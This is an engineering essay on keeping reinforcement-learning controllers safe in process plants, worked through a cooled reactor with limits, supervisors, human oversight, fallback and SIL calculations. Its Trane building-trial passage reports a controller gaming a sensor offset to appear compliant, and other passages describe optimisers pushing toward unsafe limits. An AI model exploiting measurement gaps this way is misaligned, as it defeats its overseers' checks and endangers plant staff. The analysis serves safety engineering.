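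Full cooling can bring the reactor temperature back down only while it is below about 161.8 °C. Above that, the loop is already applying full cooling, so lowering the setpoint to 160 °C has no effect. If the correction comes a few minutes too late, the plant depends on the operator stopping the reaction some other way, or on the independent trip.

Security controls would let the command through because it is authorised and unaltered. The same command is safe on a winter day with coolant at 10 °C, because the cooling can remove 1,520 kW at 162 °C. Inspecting the message therefore cannot show whether the command is safe. Checking that would require the coolant temperature and the heat balance, so it is a process engineering task.

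### How a controller arrives at 162 °C

The simplest cause is an objective that rewards output but not safety margin. The reaction runs 15% faster at 162 °C than at 160 °C, and 41% faster at 165 °C. Spare cooling capacity adds no output, so a controller scored only on output scores higher with every step toward the top of the range.

Developers can add a penalty for overheating to the reward that a reinforcement learning system is trained to maximise. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a multiple of ln(1 + e^(*T* − limit)) from the reward for each temperature sensor near the servers. The logarithm is about 0.05 when the sensor is three degrees under its limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.1 two degrees over it. Someone has to choose the multiple, which determines how heavily overheating counts. Luo, Paduraru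 and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, an account of live trials in large buildings, found it very hard to get specific values for such penalties. A smooth penalty also suits a server room better than the reactor, where 161.7 °C does no harm and 161.9 °C leads to runaway.

Setting limits one variable at a time is another cause. The cooling could hold the reactor at its 165 °C limit only with coolant below about −12 °C, but someone may have chosen that limit years ago for product quality, and it looks safe beside a 168 °C alarm. The mistake does no harm while operators keep the reactor at 160 °C, so nobody has a reason to look for it until an optimiser starts to use the whole range. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, a 2020 paper on chemical processes, warns that erratic constraint specifications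 can be dangerous where a process is sensitive.

The third cause is error in the simulator or model. Suppose the developers' simulator overstates the cooling by 2%, at 10.2 kW per degree instead of 10. In the simulator, 162 °C leaves about 12 kW to spare. The best simulated setpoint is about 162.1 °C, which is just inside the simulated boundary but past the real one. A 2% error in the other direction would limit the controller to about 161.5 °C and reduce the plant's output by roughly 2%.

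Optimisation also makes the harmful kind of error more likely to matter, because software that picks the best of many predicted results tends to pick options whose results the model overestimates. Zhan and colleagues describe how training on past records can produce falsely optimistic values for actions outside the data, and how these errors build up. According to *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), flexible neural-network models can have large errors where data are sparse. For the reactor, that includes the edge of its cooling capacity.

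Luo and colleagues devised a useful test for this. They changed one command at a time and compared the model's predicted response with what engineers expected. In early versions, the predictions did not change with the commands, although the overall prediction error was low. For the reactor, engineers could raise the setpoint by 1 °C and check that the predicted valve position rises from about 89% to 95%.

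### Limits that move with the plant

The first engineering answer to unsafe setpoints is a safe operating limit that includes some margin. In data centres, for example, a common class of server tolerates air up to 32 °C, and many operators keep the room well below what their equipment can stand, according to *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

A fixed limit must be safe in the worst conditions, so it is wasteful in others. Engineers can avoid this waste by calculating the limit from the plant's state. The table assumes clean cooling surfaces.

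| Coolant temperature | Highest temperature that full cooling can hold | Limit that keeps 5% of cooling in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 162.9 °C | 162.1 °C |
| 20 °C | 161.8 °C | 161.0 °C |
| 25 °C | 161.2 °C | 160.4 °C |
| 30 °C | 160.6 °C | 159.8 °C |
| 35 °C | 160.0 °C | 159.2 °C |

A fixed limit for coolant up to 35 °C would have to be 159.2 °C. A limit that moves with coolant temperature allows 162.1 °C on the coldest days, and the reaction runs about 22% faster there than at 159.2 °C. The calculation also has to account for fouling. Once fouling reduces the cooling to 9.5 kW per degree, the limit for coolant at 20 °C drops from 161.0 to 160.2 °C.

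Luo and colleagues limited a temperature in a real plant according to another measurement. The limit stayed at one level while that measurement was low, fell linearly to a second level as it rose, and never went above a fixed ceiling. Their controller had to respect 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the plant's predicted response. Facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down all their rules. Some combinations of limits left no permitted command. In other cases, the limits barred the new controller from moves the old one was making, and the team relaxed them.

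Relaxing a limit in an office building is reasonable after talking to the people who know the cooling plant, but relaxing one on the reactor would be a modification that needs its own review.

A moving limit also depends on more sensors than a fixed one. If the coolant thermometer reads 20 °C when the coolant is at 25 °C, the system will allow 161.0 °C when the cooling can hold only 161.2 °C.

Rate limits restrict how fast the setpoint moves. A jump from 160 to 161.5 °C is dangerous even though the cooling can hold 161.5 °C, because a loop that overshoots by half a degree will carry the reactor past the boundary. If the controller may raise the setpoint by only 0.5 °C an hour, the overshoot is smaller and people have a few hours to notice the valve climbing from 89% to 92%, 95% and 98%. If nobody notices, the fourth step still leads to runaway. The limit should apply only to increases, since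 a plant in trouble needs to cool quickly.

### Overriding the command

Something outside the learned controller has to enforce these limits. Clause 10.2.3 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, describes a supervision function that does this. In its simplest form, a conventional program calculates an acceptable range from the plant's inputs and limits the AI's output to that range. If the controller's output is 162 °C when the coolant is at 20 °C, the program lowers it to 161 °C.

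One of the technical report's two reservations about simple limits is that they can restrict a learned component so much that its behaviour mimics the limiter. This would happen at the reactor if the controller optimised only output, because its requests would always exceed the limit and the limiter would determine every setpoint. The plant could then use the formula instead of the learned model. A learned controller is useful only if it has other things to optimise, such as feed rate or energy use.

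The other reservation is that a limit on the command doesn't account for the reactor's current state, which matters when the system responds slowly. If the reactor is at 161.5 °C and the coolant is warming, a setpoint of 161 °C is within limits but may come too late.

For such systems, the report suggests methods from control theory, such as barrier functions, that work with an invariant set. If the process starts in this set of states, the available control can keep it there under any conditions up to a stated worst case. With coolant steady at 20 °C, the reactor's set is every temperature up to 161.8 °C. If the coolant could warm to 25 °C before the reactor cools down, the boundary drops to 161.2 °C. The supervisor compares the measured temperature with this boundary and hands the plant to a conventional stabilising controller before the reactor reaches it. The report recommends using barrier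 functions as triggers in this way because they do not steer the plant back to safer conditions.

In *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, Bo, Yin and Liu (2023) combined invariant sets with reinforcement learning on a simulated chemical reactor. They used the invariant set to design the reward and choose the starting states for training, and they kept a table of back-up moves for live use. Training needed much less data, and the reactor remained stable. The method also retrains the controller whenever the process leaves the set, which would be hard to reconcile with approving each version before use. The table is easier to accept, since engineers can check it in advance.

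### Building the limit into training

Researchers also try to teach controllers to respect limits. They usually treat this as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its reward while keeping the expected total of a second quantity, the cost, below a threshold. The cost might be the minutes spent above 161.8 °C. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated process-control problems, lists several ways to solve a constrained problem like this, including fixed penalties, penalties whose weight the algorithm adjusts during training, and algorithms that apply the constraint to each update of the policy.

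*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that the guarantee is only statistical. If the threshold is an average of one minute a day, an agent that stays within the boundary for 99 days and spends 100 minutes over it on the next has met its constraint. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) calls constraint satisfaction in expectation inadequate for safety-critical engineering and instead works with the probability of a violation. That is closer to what a safety engineer needs, but the probability still has to be very small, because a 1% chance of a runaway each day would mean three or four a year on average.

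This kind of training is still worth doing, because a controller that rarely commands 162 °C rarely needs correcting. But any error in the simulator carries over to the guarantee, so the training can't replace the supervisor.

### Counting violations

Zhan and colleagues ran the most informative comparison on real equipment, in a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Each of several controllers ran the room for six hours at each of three server loads. To make the task harder, the researchers limited the air reaching the servers to 22 °C, compared with 25 °C in a commercial data centre. Two learned controllers, a cooling method from earlier research and a general-purpose algorithm, used less energy but did badly at keeping to the limit, so a comparison of energy use alone could have favoured them. The researchers' own controller, which uses a physics-based model and stays close to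 past operation, had no violations.

They then ran their controller in a commercial data centre in China for about 2,000 hours in total, starting with 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room. It improved cooling efficiency by 14 to 21% without a violation. That is a good result, but 2,000 hours is less than three months of continuous running. They needed the test room because operators do not tolerate violations at production sites, which is also why violation counts are scarce.

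Another comparison comes closer to testing the override. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that researchers had far fewer temperature violations when they first trained a controller to imitate existing operation and then corrected its commands before use than when they put penalties in the reward. The controller still saved substantial power. Because the researchers changed both the training and the handling of commands, the correction may account for only part of the improvement.

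These results fit the engineering argument, but they all come from cooling systems. A server room that gets two degrees too warm recovers when the fans speed up. The reactor doesn't recover this way, so a low violation rate is much weaker evidence of safety for the reactor.

### Google's cooling controller and its successors

Google's data centres are the best-known case of learned control with explicit limits. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, built a system that recommended cooling settings to staff. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that it cut cooling energy by around 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the figure for lack of peer review and reproducibility.

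Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system was controlling the cooling directly by August 2018. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud used thousands of sensor readings to predict the effects of possible actions, and the system chose the action predicted to use the least energy while meeting the constraints. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, several of which match the engineering measures above. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the rest against limits that the operators had set, and the local control system checked them again against its own. If the AI still broke a constraint, control moved smoothly to a neutral state, with conventional rules as back-up. Operators could also take over at any time.

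Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings as a result. The savings still grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. These are Google's own figures, and the announcement does not include how often the safeguards acted.

This work continued in two directions. Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) reported in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* that a learned controller could safely regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor after a few hours of exploration. Luo and colleagues then worked with the building-management firm Trane to adapt the data-centre algorithm for a university and a mixed-use commercial building. For three months at each site, they alternated days between the learned controller and Trane's existing rules. Energy use was about 9% lower under the learned controller at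 one site and 13% lower at the other.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as reinforcement learning but leaves out Google's data-centre system because there is no public primary source for it. Luo and colleagues, some of them from DeepMind, say the core algorithm is similar to Google's. Either way, the method depends on correct predictions.

Their controller scored up to 100,000 candidate commands every five minutes. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each command, and the controller rejected it if the average prediction plus the spread between networks exceeded a limit. With a limit of 45 °F, for example, it would reject a command with an average prediction of 44.6 °F and a spread of 0.6 °F. This method reduces the risk of choosing a command whose predicted results are too good, although ten networks trained on the same data can make the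 same mistake. The controller broke the limits on plant conditions about as often as Trane's rules did, partly because some limits were too tight for either. The trials were too short to test individual safeguards by removing them.

A process-safety engineer would worry that the controller deliberately tried less certain commands 5% of the time, or about 14 times on each day it was in control. It chose only among commands that it predicted would stay within the limits, but near the reactor's boundary one wrong prediction would be enough to exceed them.

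The other is a case that Luo and colleagues present as a success. The building's cold water had a limit of 45 °F, measured by a sensor on the main pipe. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher, so the controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced 45 °F on the main sensor. This is clever if the main sensor is the accurate one. If not, the controller has learned to exceed the true limit while the main sensor shows compliance. An optimiser at the reactor could exploit a faulty thermometer in the same way, and an error of 2 °C there is more than the whole margin.

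### Should limits change as a plant gains experience?

Gamble and Gao planned to widen the system's boundaries as the technology matured. CISA and ASD's ACSC also link limits to maturity, but they suggest changing the kind of limit. In their advice on anomaly detection, they tell operators to establish safe operating bounds for OT devices to detect drift, model changes or security risks. They do not recommend that the control system refuse a command that crosses one of these bounds, but they do want thresholds for returning to non-AI control.

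They add that, as operators gain experience, "software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection of increasingly sophisticated faults". "Setpoints" here probably means the fixed values that trigger an alarm or cut-off, since a control target is not a threshold. The word is commonly used this way in industry.

On one reading, the sentence describes an extra layer of monitoring. A plant starts with fixed limits, and as its staff gain experience they also look for faults that no single limit would reveal, such as a coolant valve at 95% when the heat balance predicts 89%. The phrase "increasingly sophisticated faults" supports this reading, as does the agencies' only monitoring example, a maintenance model that cannot write to the plant. Process-safety engineers would have little objection to this approach. They would keep the fixed limit unchanged and ask what the operator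 should do when the detector sounds and whether there is time to do it.

On the other reading, the ordinary meaning of "shift from", the detector replaces the fixed limit. At the reactor, the plant would remove the 161 °C limit and rely on a model of what is unusual. If the model's training data include many winter days at 162 °C, it may not flag that temperature in spring. It can also miss a slow change. If the controller raises the setpoint by 0.1 °C a week and the plant keeps retraining the detector on recent data, each new value will look normal, and the reactor will cross the boundary in the nineteenth week.

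Testing would also change. With the current limit, a technician can enter 162 °C with coolant at 20 °C, confirm that the system refuses it, and expect the same result next year. A detector's response depends on its training data, so the plant would have to repeat the tests after every retraining. Replacing the limit with a detector would also count as a modification under management of change, and the plant would need to revisit any hazard study that relied on the limit.

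ISO/IEC TR 5469 accepts learned monitors where the outputs "defy conventional modelling techniques", provided there is a justification of how independent the monitor is from the system it watches. The reactor's temperature limit does not qualify, because an engineer can calculate it from two formulas. A learned monitor is easier to defend for a hazard with no such formula, such as foaming that depends on trace impurities in the feed.

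The agencies more likely meant the first reading, but a manager who wants fewer interruptions or slightly more output has a reason to prefer the second. The agencies could remove the doubt by stating that fixed limits stay in place for every hazard engineers can calculate.

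## Human supervision and fallback

A limit can block a bad setpoint and a detector can flag one, but a person usually has to decide what the plant does next. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that "humans are responsible for functional safety". They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. They want failsafe mechanisms that revert to conventional automation or manual control, and they want operators to be able to disable AI features in vendors' products. They also want staff to keep the manual skills they would need while the AI is off.

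"Human in the loop" can describe three jobs. A person can approve each command before it takes effect, monitor a controller that acts alone and intervene when needed, or take over after the controller fails. The agencies distinguish passive from active AI, but these jobs also differ in how much time and information the person has.

### Approving each command

An optimiser that runs every five minutes, as Google's cooling controller did, would produce 288 recommendations a day. If one in 10,000 were dangerous, the plant would receive a dangerous one about every 35 days. With five crews sharing the work, each crew would see one about twice a year, and the months of sound recommendations in between would leave it poorly prepared to spot the dangerous one.

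With clean cooling surfaces and coolant at 20 °C, the cooled reactor is safe at 161 °C and runs away at 162 °C, so an unsafe temperature would not look unusual to the operator. To tell the two apart, the operator needs to know the highest temperature the cooling can hold, and a program that can display that limit can also enforce it. Operator approval adds most when the operator has information the software lacks, for example that a colleague is about to isolate a coolant pump for repair.

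An approval step can even remove one of the plant's safeguards. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, a conference paper on independent protection layers (IPLs), Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) rule out relying on operators to correct their own errors. The cause, such as fatigue or a gap in knowledge, may persist. An operator who approves 162 °C has arguably made an error. If the same person then has to answer the alarm, as is likely on a night shift, a strict analyst would not count the response as a protection layer. Even if the plant argues that the model started the event, an operator who saw no danger in the setpoint may also be slow to understand the alarm.

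### Watching and stepping in

The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". At the reactor, the escalation starts very slowly. If the vessel and its contents absorb 120,000 kJ for each degree they warm, the time in seconds to warm by one degree is 120,000 divided by the surplus heat in kilowatts.

At 162 °C, with full cooling, the surplus is only 16 kW. The reactor takes about 42 minutes to reach 163 °C, but the surplus keeps growing, and the last degree before the 168 °C alarm takes about 3 minutes. The whole climb lasts about 75 minutes, or 45 if the control loop overshoots to 162.5 °C at the start.

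For most of that time the operator sees a temperature only a degree or two above its setpoint. The fully open coolant valve is a better clue. An alarm that sounds when the valve has been fully open for five minutes and the reactor is above its setpoint would come at least 40 minutes before the temperature alarm. The agencies suggest something similar for AI that updates control logic, with safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state used to create points where a person steps in.

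The agencies expect reliance on AI to erode manual skill, but they also list maintained training as a benefit of human oversight. Both can be true, depending on the overseer's tasks. An operator who only approves setpoints keeps watching the process but gets no practice in moving a valve. Yokogawa listed less manual intervention among the gains at the Fadhili gas plant, but this also gives operators less practice. The agencies cite no studies of operators on either point, and they offer no way for a plant to measure whether its staff are losing skill.

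### When an operator counts as a safeguard

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), process-safety engineers assign a failure probability to the operator's response, just as they do to the trip. Suppose the learned controller drives the reactor to its alarm once every two years and the operator fails to stop the rise one time in ten. The trip then has to act once every 20 years. If the analysis gives the operator no credit, the trip has to act once every two years, which may raise the SIL it needs.

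HSE gives 0.1 as the typical failure probability for an operator and 0.01 as the lowest a plant can claim. Company practice has varied more widely. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards*, a 2013 conference presentation, reported that some companies gave alarms no credit, while others credited them with reducing risk by a factor of up to 100.

The credit applies only under certain conditions. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* counts the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment that carries it out as one function, so the function fails if a valve sticks, even when the operator responds correctly. Bridges and colleagues require the layer to be independent, meaning that no single failure may disable both it and another layer. Each response needs a written guide that covers the immediate action, how to decide whether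 the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. Every operator who might be on shift, including holiday cover, needs training in it.

It is hard to make the reactor's alarm independent. If the alarm shares the control loop's thermometer, it also shares that thermometer's errors. If it shares the trip's thermometer, one fault can disable both the alarm and the trip. A strict design gives the alarm its own thermometer.

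Sources differ on how much time the operator needs. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, a trade article by Rajeshkumar M. (2026), gives 10 to 15 minutes. Bridges and colleagues want more than 10 minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant, and more than 5 if everything happens in the control room. They also want the response to take no more than half the time before the process becomes unsafe. They accept a failure probability of 0.1 without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes and explicit instructions, can act without help, and can see whether the action is working.

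They also expect the plant to prove the claim with drills. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to ensure that the response really has a 90% chance of success. Drills can test this, but it takes many of them. Operators who fail one time in ten would still pass 20 drills in a row about 12% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than 0.1, the plant would need 29 successes in a row, and for 0.01 it would need 299. These numbers assume that drills resemble the real event, but an operator who knows that a drill is coming probably responds faster than one who isn't expecting an alarm.

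The same method would work for measuring over-reliance on AI. Trainers could insert a dangerous recommendation into a simulator session and record how many operators reject it and how long they take.

Several standards cover alarms. HSE recognises BS EN 62682, on alarm management in the process industries, as good practice. HSE classes an alarm as a "low integrity" function if the alarm and the operator's response together reduce the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to 10. If the factor is above 10, the alarm counts as a safety instrumented system and comes under BS EN 61511. HSE also lists EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm design from a British equipment users' association. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, a conference paper, draws on the American standard ISA-18.2 and considers how nuisance alarms and floods of alarms make operators less dependable. The agencies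 ask that false alarms be rare but name none of these standards.

### Twelve minutes at the reactor

The reactor's alarm sounds at 168 °C, and the reactor trips at 175 °C. The table shows how many minutes pass between the two with the coolant valve fully open, and how much more time the operator would have if the alarm sounded at 166 °C.

| Cooling per degree | Coolant temperature | Alarm at 168 °C | Alarm at 166 °C |
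|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kW (clean) | 20 °C | 11.9 min | 19.1 min |
| 10 kW (clean) | 36 °C | 10.4 min | 16.0 min |
| 8.8 kW (fouled) | 20 °C | 10.2 min | 15.7 min |
| 8.8 kW (fouled) | 36 °C | 9.2 min | 13.8 min |

Under a ten-minute rule, an analyst can credit the operator's response as a safeguard when the cooling is clean, but not on a hot day when it is fouled. An analyst who did the calculation once, for a clean reactor in mild weather, would therefore credit a safeguard that is missing when the reactor is most likely to run away.

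A small sensor error has a similar effect. If the alarm's thermometer reads 1 °C low, the alarm sounds when the true temperature is 169 °C and leaves the operator 9.3 minutes, even with clean cooling and coolant at 20 °C. If it reads 5 °C low, the operator has little more than 2 minutes.

Part of the available time passes before the operator's response takes effect. The operator cannot open the coolant valve any further, so the defined action must be something else, such as stopping the feed or adding cold solvent, and neither stops the heat at once. Counting the time only up to the trip at 175 °C is cautious, since the vessel does not fail at that temperature. But an operator who acts after that point is too late to prevent a demand on the trip.

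Under the stricter tests of Bridges and colleagues, none of the times in the 168 °C column justifies a failure probability of 0.1 without further calculation. On a hot day with fouled cooling, half of the 9.2 minutes available is 4.6, which is too short even for an action from the control room. Moving the alarm to 166 °C and giving the operator a button that stops the feed would leave more than 5 minutes in all four cases, even after halving. But 166 °C is only one degree above the top of the controller's permitted range, so the plant would first have to cut that range to what the cooling can hold. Otherwise the alarm would sound so often that operators would stop trusting it.

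### Handing the plant back

Falling back from a learned controller to conventional control changes a plant while it is running. The agencies want AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations", but they do not discuss the condition of the process at the moment of the switch, or whether the conventional control still works after a long time out of use.

Suppose the learned controller moves the coolant valve directly and is holding the reactor at 161.5 °C, with coolant at 20 °C and the valve at 98%. Then it fails, and the conventional loop takes over with the valve at 83%, the position it last used, which was on a winter day. Cooling drops about 210 kW below the heat release. In less than three minutes the reactor passes 161.8 °C, and after that even full cooling cannot bring the temperature back down.

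A well-tuned loop would reopen the valve in time, but a loop that nobody has used for two years may still have settings that suited cleaner cooling surfaces or a different valve. Bumpless transfer, the standard remedy for the jump in valve position, has the idle loop keep copying the actual position so that it starts from 98%, but it does not correct bad tuning.

Even a perfect transfer would leave little margin. At 161.5 °C, full cooling removes only 28 kW more than the reaction releases, so the reactor takes about half an hour to cool by one degree. Any disturbance during that time, such as warmer coolant, could start a runaway. The learned controller therefore has to stay far enough from the boundary for the fallback to prevent a runaway, even if the learned controller could run closer.

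The reason for the switch also affects how quickly the plant must make it. The agencies suggest thresholds for cases in which outputs "fall below performance and safety thresholds", as if both kinds of failure called for the same response. If a model's predictions have become slightly less accurate, the plant can wait for a steady period and lower the temperature before it switches, but it must switch immediately if the controller's target is 162 °C.

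Regular use would keep the fallback working. In the Trane building trials, alternating days between the two controllers also kept the existing rules working. A reactor could run one shift a month on its conventional loop. The plant would lose a little output, but its operators would discover a badly tuned loop when nothing else was wrong.

### Two days by hand

Manual control, the other fallback the agencies mention, is a much bigger step. The OT Cyber Coalition, a Washington industry group, argues in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (17 November 2026) that resilience should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. The coalition cites a finding that only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's article *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

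The figure comes from the annual industrial security survey that the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, published on 10 November. SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep up safe production for that long without the central control system. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that 15% said they could, 34% called themselves partially capable, and 40% did not know.

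These are opinions from security staff, not test results. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, adds that the survey had seven vendor sponsors, several of which sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. An earlier SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan to run in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. Having such a plan is much easier than producing safely by hand for two days, so the two figures do not show a decline.

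SANS asked about losing the central control system altogether, so its 15% figure does not measure how many plants could cope without a learned controller. A plant that switches off an optimiser still has its conventional loops, screens and alarms. The figure is relevant if the AI and the control system fail together, or if the conventional loops turn out not to work.

The 40% who did not know are more worrying, because a plant could find out by trying. Hinton reports that only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. A separate SANS survey of security leaders found that 83% of incident exercises require enterprise IT security staff to attend, but only 58% require plant managers and front-line operators. SANS does not say how many leaders answered.

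Staffing adds to the problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations could have delayed or severely weakened incident response if they lost one or two key people, and that a third are deploying AI or automation to make up for possible shortages. Threat detection is the most common investment, so few of these tools are likely to be learned controllers. But a plant that used a learned controller to reduce its operating staff would have fewer people available to take over from it.

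SANS recommends testing the plans at least annually with the operators who would run the plant by hand. For the reactor, a crew would hold the temperature steady by moving the coolant valve themselves. They should start at 155 °C. With coolant at 20 °C, full cooling has about 466 kW in reserve at that temperature, compared with 150 kW at the usual 160 °C.

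## Independent protection and the proof it requires

A crew that can run the cooled reactor by hand and a conventional loop that takes over smoothly both reduce how often the reactor needs its independent trip. The reactor will still sometimes need it, so engineers have to decide how reliable the trip must be. The required reliability depends largely on how often the learned controller will push the reactor towards 175 °C, and a new controller has no operating record from which to estimate that.

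### Keeping the trip separate

The safety instrumented system (SIS) that trips the reactor needs its own thermometer, logic unit and feed valve. If it shares any of them with the basic process control system (BPCS), one breakdown can both start an accident and disable the defence against it. Suppose the plant saves money by connecting the trip to the control thermometer, which sticks at a low reading once in 100 years. The control loop then closes the coolant valve, and neither the trip nor an alarm on the same thermometer acts. If the relief valve fails one time in 100, this fault alone bursts the vessel once in 10,000 years. That is 20 times the plant's target (5 in a million a year, used in the calculation below), however good the logic unit is.

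Clause 9.4 of IEC 61511-1 requires engineers to assess whether protection layers are independent, diverse and physically separate, and whether they could have failures in common with each other or with the basic process control system (BPCS). Ed Marszal, president of the process-safety consultancy Kenexis and a contributor since 1994 to ISA 84, the American committee that works on the standard, goes through the clause in a podcast. Even separate hardware can share a failure. Two flow transmitters with their own connections to a pipe can plug at the same time, because the same fluid runs past both. A single switch that bypasses several devices is another shared weakness.

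Many control systems have a "hot backup", a second controller that takes over when the first one fails. Under a note to clause 9.3.5 of the 2016 edition, the two are not independent, because they share parts such as the backplane and the mechanism that switches between them. The backup also takes over only if the system detects the failure. Marszal contrasts this with a safety controller, whose channels all run continuously and compare results.

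A backup copy of a learned controller gives even weaker protection, since the same model with the same inputs produces the same bad setpoint. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, suggests combining duplicate models with diversity, such as by using different teams, training data or sensors. This helps against a mistake by one team but does little about a hot day missing from the plant's records if every team has to train on those records.

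### Safety integrity levels

For a function that acts no more than once a year, each safety integrity level (SIL) covers a range of the average probability that the function fails when needed. The inverse of that probability is the risk reduction factor, so a trip that fails one time in 50 reduces the risk 50-fold.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
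| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For functions that act more often or continuously, the standards use dangerous failures per hour instead, and SIL 1 begins at one such failure in 100,000 hours.

A safety integrity level (SIL) requires more than reliable components. *Functional safety* (2016), a conference paper on the second edition of IEC 61511, points out that engineers cannot fully predict how programmable systems will fail. So the requirements for design and testing also become stricter as the SIL rises.

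### How much credit an ordinary control system can claim

A BPCS does not have to meet IEC 61511, so four clauses in Part 1 of the standard (2016 edition) limit how much a risk analysis may rely on the BPCS.

| Clause | Limit |
|---|---|
| 8.2.2 | Analysts may not assume that the BPCS starts dangerous events less often than once in 100,000 hours |
| 9.3.2 | A protection layer in the BPCS may claim a risk reduction of no more than 10 |
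| 9.3.4 | Analysts may count one BPCS layer if the BPCS started the event, and two if something else did |
| 9.3.5 | Each BPCS layer must be separate enough from the cause, and from the other layer, to earn its credit |

*The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) quotes clause 9.3.4 in full and identifies it as the major change for control systems. The limit of 10 is almost the same as in the first edition, which required a claim of less than 10. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* reports a maximum total of 100, which is the product of two layers worth 10 each.

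Marszal explains the counting with a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow fails, the tubes can overheat and burst. Suppose the flow control loop fails and the analyst wants to credit two defences, an alarm on tube temperature and an automatic cut to the smallest safe flame. The failed loop and both defences run through the BPCS, which makes three, so the analyst may credit only one defence. If the flow instead fails because a pump with a manual switch in the field stops, the analyst may credit both.

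The limit of two is a judgement about shared parts. According to Marszal, a fault tree, which traces how combinations of failures lead to an accident, shows that two layers sharing only the central processor can reach a combined factor of 100 but not 1,000. Reaching 100 requires each layer to have its own sensors, input and output cards, and valves.

#### Where the figure of 0.1 comes from

One failure in 100,000 hours is about one in 11 years, which most companies round to 0.1 failures a year. In an earlier episode, Kenexis calls clause 8.2.2 the most disputed sentence in the standard, because people in nearly every risk study object that control loops fail less often than that. Marszal thinks they are right about the hardware. If every loop failed once in ten years, even a small plant with 100 loops would have ten failures a year, which he considers pessimistic.

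He defends the figure because it allows for human error. Plants often change ordinary control loops without formal review, and an operator can leave a loop in manual mode and forget it. A company that wants to claim a lower rate has to design and maintain the loop as a SIL 1 safety-critical controller.

The same clause limits how low a rate analysts can assume, but it doesn't tell them when 0.1 is too low for a learned controller. Company standards usually supply 0.1 for any control loop, and Marszal notes that the people who chose it did not examine the particular loop. A risk team assessing "temperature control fails" will probably enter 0.1 whether an engineer designed the controller or a training run produced it. That figure is based on experience with loops that fail only when something breaks or somebody makes a mistake, but an optimiser that maximises output can push the reactor towards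 its limit several times a year with nothing broken.

### The reactor's calculation

Suppose the company tolerates a burst reactor vessel no more than 5 times in a million years. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the failure probability of each layer, leaving out the trip, and divide by the target:

required risk reduction = (controller failures per year × operator × relief valve) ÷ 0.000005

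The case with a conventional controller uses the standard figures of 0.1 controller failures a year and failure probabilities of 0.1 for the operator and 0.01 for the relief valve. The other two cases assume that the learned controller drives the reactor towards runaway once a year.

| Case | Controller failures a year | Operator fails | Relief valve fails | Vessel bursts per year without the trip | Trip must reduce risk by |
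|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 20 (SIL 1) |
| Learned controller | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 200 (SIL 2) |
| Learned controller, no credit for the operator | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2,000 (SIL 3) |

The operator's credit can be lost however skilled the operator is, for example if fouled cooling leaves less than ten minutes between the alarm and the trip. If the relief valve were also too small for the runaway, the trip would have to reduce the risk 200,000-fold, which is more than the upper limit of SIL 4. Derbyshire notes that the 2016 edition gives guidance on avoiding SIL 4 and does not cover application programming for it, so a plant in that position has to change the process.

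#### What a higher SIL costs

For a single trip that engineers test at regular intervals, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly the rate of hidden dangerous failures multiplied by half the time between tests. Suppose that the reactor's trip develops a hidden fault once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year. With a test every year, the probability is

0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01,

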